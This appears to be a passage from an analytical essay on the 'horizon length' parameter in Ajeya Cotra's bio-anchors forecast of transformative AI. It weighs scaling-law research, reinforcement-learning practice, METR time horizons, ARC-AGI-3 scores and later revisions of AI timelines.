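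The alternative is to fit scaling laws to the task itself. That takes many carefully tuned runs, which only a handful of organisations can afford. Chinchilla also showed that even OpenAI had got such measurements wrong. This approach works only for training methods that already exist.

Developers can also change the horizon by starting with easy versions of a task and working up (a curriculum), or by training on one task and transferring the result to another. Most of the training then happens on short tasks, with only a little on the long one. The post suggests splitting training into phases and applying the formula to each, which the researcher had not tried. Predicting text would have a horizon of one token, and the later phase in which people rate a model's answers would have a longer one.

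A commenter read the post as an argument about the exponent α. Published values ran from about 0.3 to 1.6, which by the commenter's mental arithmetic changed the data requirement by about 15 orders of magnitude. The researcher replied that the theoretical case made α = 1 more likely than not, and that the main difficulty was estimating the horizon length H, even if α were known. The researcher would keep Cotra's broad range for H but lean towards short horizons, because developers had often turned long tasks into short learning problems. The commenter agreed that long tasks might need less data with imitation and fine-tuning, and said this was a large part of why they expected transformative AI much sooner than Cotra did.

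Cotra could accept nearly all of this. Her H describes a training setup, so a good curriculum lowers H without changing the formula, and she lists several such shortcuts. But this makes the formula very hard to test. If a developer trains a model on a long task with little compute, one can always say that the effective horizon must have been short. To predict the compute needed, one has to know beforehand how the developer will train the model, and nobody knew that for a transformative model.

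### When cost rises faster than the horizon

The corrections so far mostly mean that long horizons need less compute than the formula implies. Exploration, which the digit task left out, can make them need far more. Suppose only one sequence of actions earns a reward. With four possible actions per step, there are about a million sequences of ten steps and a trillion of twenty, so doubling the length from ten to twenty multiplies the search by about a million.

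Most tasks are much easier than this worst case. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed the best possible play exactly for 155 simple game environments. In 104 of them, an agent could play perfectly by choosing the action that would turn out best on average if all later moves were random. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for Dota, solved 80 of those 104 within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51.

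Laidlaw and colleagues use "effective horizon" differently from Cotra, to mean roughly the number of steps an agent must search ahead before random play is a good enough guide to the rest of the game. The practice needed grows exponentially with this number, which in most of their environments is far smaller than the length of the game. The number also predicts how much an agent gains from extra rewards along the way or from initial training on human data. By this account, a long game takes a lot of practice only if the agent has to look far ahead, so two games of the same length can require enormously different amounts.

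Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for long chains of steps where the only feedback is whether the final result was right. Each later step blurs the evidence about an earlier one. If 85 percent of the signal survives each step, about 20 percent survives ten steps and 0.03 percent survives fifty, so each additional ten steps multiplies the number of samples needed by about five. Emadi's "critical horizon" is the longest distance over which a given number of samples is enough. In an example from chip manufacturing, 10,000 test results are enough to trace a fault back about 47 stages. Running many attempts in parallel helps only a little, because attempts from the same starting point tend to succeed or fail together.

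Checking intermediate steps avoids the exponential growth, but the number of checks must rise almost in proportion to the length of the chain. Emadi's theorem assumes that the steps blur the evidence in this way, and a model that can recover from an early mistake might still learn from final results. But long mathematical proofs and long programs have many steps that must all be right. For these tasks, the proportional formula could underestimate the training cost unless the developer can check intermediate steps.

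*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of turns a language-model agent may take before a training attempt ends. On AppWorld, a test of operating simulated apps, raising the limit improved the success rate up to a point and then made no consistent difference, while training cost kept growing linearly. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which starting with a high limit made training collapse or taught agents to waste steps, and raising the limit gradually worked better. Its own method sets the limit slightly above the 90th percentile of the lengths of the agent's successful attempts. This method achieved the best success rates with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and cut the tokens processed per training step by up to 25 percent.

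The linear growth in this experiment is in the compute used per attempt, which rises almost by definition when attempts get longer. Zhang and colleagues changed how long agents could spend on a fixed set of tasks, so the experiment does not show whether inherently longer tasks need more attempts.

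## Did later systems need long-horizon training?

OpenAI Five started from random parameters and learned only by playing Dota. The developers of later general-purpose models did most of the training on a much easier source of feedback, and trained the models on long tasks only afterwards.

### Prediction first, long tasks later

Developers usually start by pretraining a model to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text. They then train it on good answers written by people and on people's ratings of its own answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code. A program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This stage grew quickly from 2024, when developers began releasing models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

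Pretraining gives feedback on every token, or about every 0.3 subjective seconds. In reinforcement learning, an attempt might run to 10,000 tokens, about 50 subjective minutes, before the model gets a single reward. Nottingham's *why don't we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?* cites Toby Ord's estimate that such a reward carries one bit of information, while pretraining supplies 3 to 16 bits per token. For an attempt of that length, reinforcement learning therefore provides 30,000 to 160,000 times less information per token.

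Fifty minutes falls within Cotra's medium band, but the average data point over the whole training run is still short. If a developer uses as many tokens for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the average data point lasts about 0.6 seconds, twice as long as with pretraining alone. This is because every pretraining token is a data point, while 10,000 tokens of reinforcement learning make only one. Longer attempts would barely change the average, because it depends on the total number of tokens used for reinforcement learning.

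Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning relative to pretraining. A forum post, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, quotes a chatbot's estimate that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's GPT-5 took between 10 and 200 percent as much compute as pretraining. The estimate is weak evidence, but even 200 percent would keep the average horizon length below one second.

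This recipe makes it harder to extrapolate from agents trained on one game. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play are weak evidence of how much long-horizon practice a model needs when it has already learned most of what the task requires. Cotra's long-horizon estimate assigns the long horizon to every data point, including those the model could have learned from in a second.

Cotra had allowed for such shortcuts in 2020. Pretraining is imitation on a huge scale and serves the same purpose as the 971,000 human games that AlphaStar copied. Human ratings shorten the wait for feedback because a person can judge a plan before anyone carries it out. The overall training method resembles her case of an agent that must keep moving left, which needs only a few long examples.

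It was unclear in advance how much compute pretraining would save. In 2021, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a rough estimate from a scaling law for transfer between text and code. For a task with a horizon ten million times that of pretraining, Shah found that pretraining a model about 1,200 times larger would cut total compute roughly 16-fold. Shah called the calculation "super bogus". It also ignores the fact that the larger model needs 1,200 times as much compute for each long example, and including that compute removes nearly all of the saving. The scaling law came from a much easier kind of transfer, so it may not apply to long tasks.

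### Does a horizon belong to a model or a task?

Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, had argued on a forum about what Cotra's horizon describes. Kokotajlo was impressed by how much GPT-3 had learned with a very short horizon, and thought a better model trained the same way might be able to do some transformative tasks. He added that even people seemed to have a horizon of about a second, because their brains update constantly.

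Shah considered this a category mistake, because a horizon is a property of a task. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, so its training data contained over 100 million examples of that length. Cotra's framework already implied that it would do well on some tasks that short. Shah's best argument was that a forecast should give different arrival dates for a model that summarises text and a model that works as a personal assistant, even if both start from the same pretraining. Horizon length was the only input in Cotra's model that could produce different dates for the two.

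Kokotajlo replied with Cotra's own definition, which measures H in subjective seconds per sample. This makes H a property of the training run, whose average can stay short even if some of its tasks last for days. Shah agreed that the wording fitted this reading, and suggested that Cotra had assumed a model trained on a single transformative task, in which case the two readings give the same H. Shah also agreed that a developer could pretrain on short examples and then fine-tune on the long task with little compute, and he had given short horizons extra weight for that reason.

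Kokotajlo's reading is better for estimating the cost of a run, because the developer pays for the samples actually used. But Shah's objection still matters, because with a run-wide average the formula no longer has a term that makes harder tasks more expensive. Difficulty then has to enter the estimate some other way, perhaps through model size or the amount of long-horizon training after pretraining. Nobody had measured either for a transformative task.

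Kokotajlo and Shah ended up fairly close: Kokotajlo put 50 percent on short horizons, 20 on medium and 10 on long, while Shah put 30, 40 and 10. Shah had already changed views once because of OpenAI Five, having expected a game as long as Dota 2 to require new methods for planning at several levels. Shah was "extremely surprised" that a standard algorithm with shaped rewards was enough.

### METR's time horizon

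METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is easily confused with Cotra's horizon length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

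METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while effective horizon length describes how long feedback took to arrive during training. A model trained only to predict the next token has an effective horizon below one second, but it may complete a coding task that takes a person ten minutes. OpenAI Five trained with much slower feedback and could not have started that task. METR also points out that the time horizon isn't how long a model works on its own, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people.

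METR's result does not support Cotra's medium band just because twenty-seven hours lies inside it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar mistake when he argues that METR's results rule out the estimate based on seconds because models can already do tasks that take people seconds. That estimate is for a brain-sized model trained on fast feedback using about 1e31 FLOP, and nobody has trained one.

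METR's results do bear on one version of the long-horizon argument. Under Cotra's formula, a model of only GPT-3's size would need about 2e29 FLOP to learn entirely from tasks lasting 27 subjective hours. That is 10,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. If training runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since then, as Alexander reports, the largest now use around 1e27 FLOP. Models must therefore have learned most of what they use on 27-hour tasks from much shorter ones.

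In 2022, a commenter on Cotra's forecast proposed looking for cases where systems progressed from short tasks to longer ones without much extra training. The rise from one hour to 27 hours is partly such a case, but developers were also lengthening the training tasks over the same period, and they don't publish by how much.

The trend in METR's time horizons is fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

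How far models get also depends heavily on how easily someone can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the time horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. The author had expected it to be about four times longer. Horizons for real work inside the companies are shorter than METR's measure suggests. At 80 percent reliability, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that estimates based on that measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

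Models do worst where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This pattern fits Cotra's idea that the speed and clarity of feedback matter more than the length of a task, but other factors could also explain it. Easily checked tasks also tend to have precise instructions and let a model test its work as it goes. Some gaps have causes other than feedback. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer visually, partly because their visual perception is poor.

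### Learning an unfamiliar game

One of Cotra's examples in 2020 was a model that learns new video games as fast as people do, which she estimated would take about 2e25 FLOP to train. GPT-4 reached that amount in 2023. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra wrote that a model trained on a range of games would count as a success if it could play a new one decently after a few hours of experience. She did not count GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples, for much the same reason as in 2020. She also excluded EfficientZero, a system that learns Atari games from about two hours of play, because it spent those hours learning facts that a person would work out within a minute, such as which way the paddle moves.

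ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is the closest current test. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* says the benchmark is meant to test whether agents can adapt "on the fly" to new interactive environments. The agents play small puzzle games without being told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people take, so a full score means finishing the games about as efficiently as a person.

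Scores depend strongly on the software around the model. The standard set-up in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other results below come from EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, and NVIDIA (2026), which built its own agent system around Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| System | Set-up | Score |
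|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Adapter for OpenAI's interface | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapter for OpenAI's interface | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Model baseline | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's agent system | 100% |
| Tufa Labs, competition winner | Open-source, runs offline | 72.56% |

With the right set-up, the best models learn these games in about as few actions as people do. But they may reason a great deal between actions, and the games are much smaller than the ones Cotra had in mind, which take a person several hours to learn.

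Memory seems to explain much of the improvement. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had already solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics but did badly on the benchmark's puzzles. Its score tripled without any new training when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress old material once the record grew too long. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

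None of these accounts describes the training in Cotra's example, where a model spends an hour learning each of billions of unfamiliar games. The models may have practised on similar puzzles, but the skill seems to have come mostly from general training and a good memory. This counts against her assumption that fast learning of a new game needs a horizon of about an hour. It doesn't test her compute estimate, because nobody has reported using 2e25 FLOP to train this skill alone, and a general model trained with that much compute did not acquire it automatically.

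### Cotra's later dates

In the 2022 update, Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised its probability by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. Much of the change concerned horizon length. In 2020, she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022, she thought automating most machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up everything else.

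Coding suits short-horizon training because there is a lot of code to learn from and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and failed experiments behind it. A model whose tasks resemble its training data also has less need to learn new skills quickly. That need was Cotra's main reason for expecting long horizons, and it raised her median to several subjective hours.

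She also gave separate weight to the possibility that training would take about as much compute as training a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Such a model has a horizon of about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds in her short-horizon band. She expected developers to add reinforcement learning, but to need far less data for it than for pretraining.

Cotra had not seen evidence that meta-learning over long tasks took less compute than she had assumed. She still expected models to learn new skills efficiently eventually, but now thought this would probably come after simpler models had greatly accelerated AI research. In a later forum comment, she estimated when a milestone substantially weaker than transformative AI would be reached, with a 25th percentile of around 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032.

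### Errors in the other inputs

In a retrospective published in February 2026, Alexander mainly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3. She expected effective compute, which also includes growth in computing power, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three quarters of that shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. When John Crox put the newer figures into a successor to Cotra's model, the result was a date of 2030.

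Some of the other inputs were wrong too, and not all in the same direction.

| Input | 2020 draft | Later figure | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold a year | 3-fold a year | Earlier |
| FLOP per dollar in 2020 | 1e17 | Nearly 1e18 | Earlier |
| Data exponent α | 0.8 | 1 for language models | Later |
| Average training horizon | Centred on hours | Probably about a second so far | Earlier, if it holds for transformative AI |

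When Shah put all the weight on short horizons, the median forecast moved about ten years earlier, to 2041. Alexander thinks the choice of horizon barely matters, because the high and low estimates cancel out. Keeping only the estimate based on hours to days gives almost the same forecast, but that shows only that this estimate sits near the middle of Cotra's range. An error in the horizon shifts the forecast by fewer years if progress is faster. The median training requirements for the short and medium bands differ by 3.5 orders of magnitude, which takes over six years to cover at 3.6-fold annual growth and about three and a half years at 10.7-fold.

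*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* rejects the method. It argues that a chain of rough guesses works if each is off by a factor of about two, but that a single guess with no connection to reality ruins the result, and averaging several such estimates only hides the problem. Horizon length is a good example of what the post objects to, since Cotra's range for it spans nine orders of magnitude. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a similar complaint from David Schneider-Joseph, who noticed that Cotra compared machine learning with the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys. The dialysis comparison would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier.

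The *Contra* post also credits much of the recent speed-up to models that reason at length before answering, which Cotra's formula for training compute does not cover. A commenter replied that such reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, and that reinforcement learning made fast gains partly because it started from almost nothing. Even if the commenter is right about cost, the post's point seems important for horizon length, because a model that can work through a long plan in writing may need less practice on long tasks.

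Newer forecasts have dropped the biological estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated programmer would need. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that an AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

Cotra's 2020 range allowed for what has happened so far. She gave short horizons a 20 percent probability, and no model has yet raised world economic growth tenfold, so the horizon that a transformative model needs is still unknown. Learning a job over several months is the most plausible remaining case for a long horizon. A new employee gradually learns what colleagues want and which ideas have already failed. METR's earlier suite contained only self-contained tasks, without back-and-forth with a person, whereas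 most human projects that last several months involve other people.

Better notes and memory might be enough for this, as they largely were for the puzzle games. If they aren't, developers may have to train models on projects that last for months. That would add another difficulty, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successful attempts, and a model that never completes such a project produces none.
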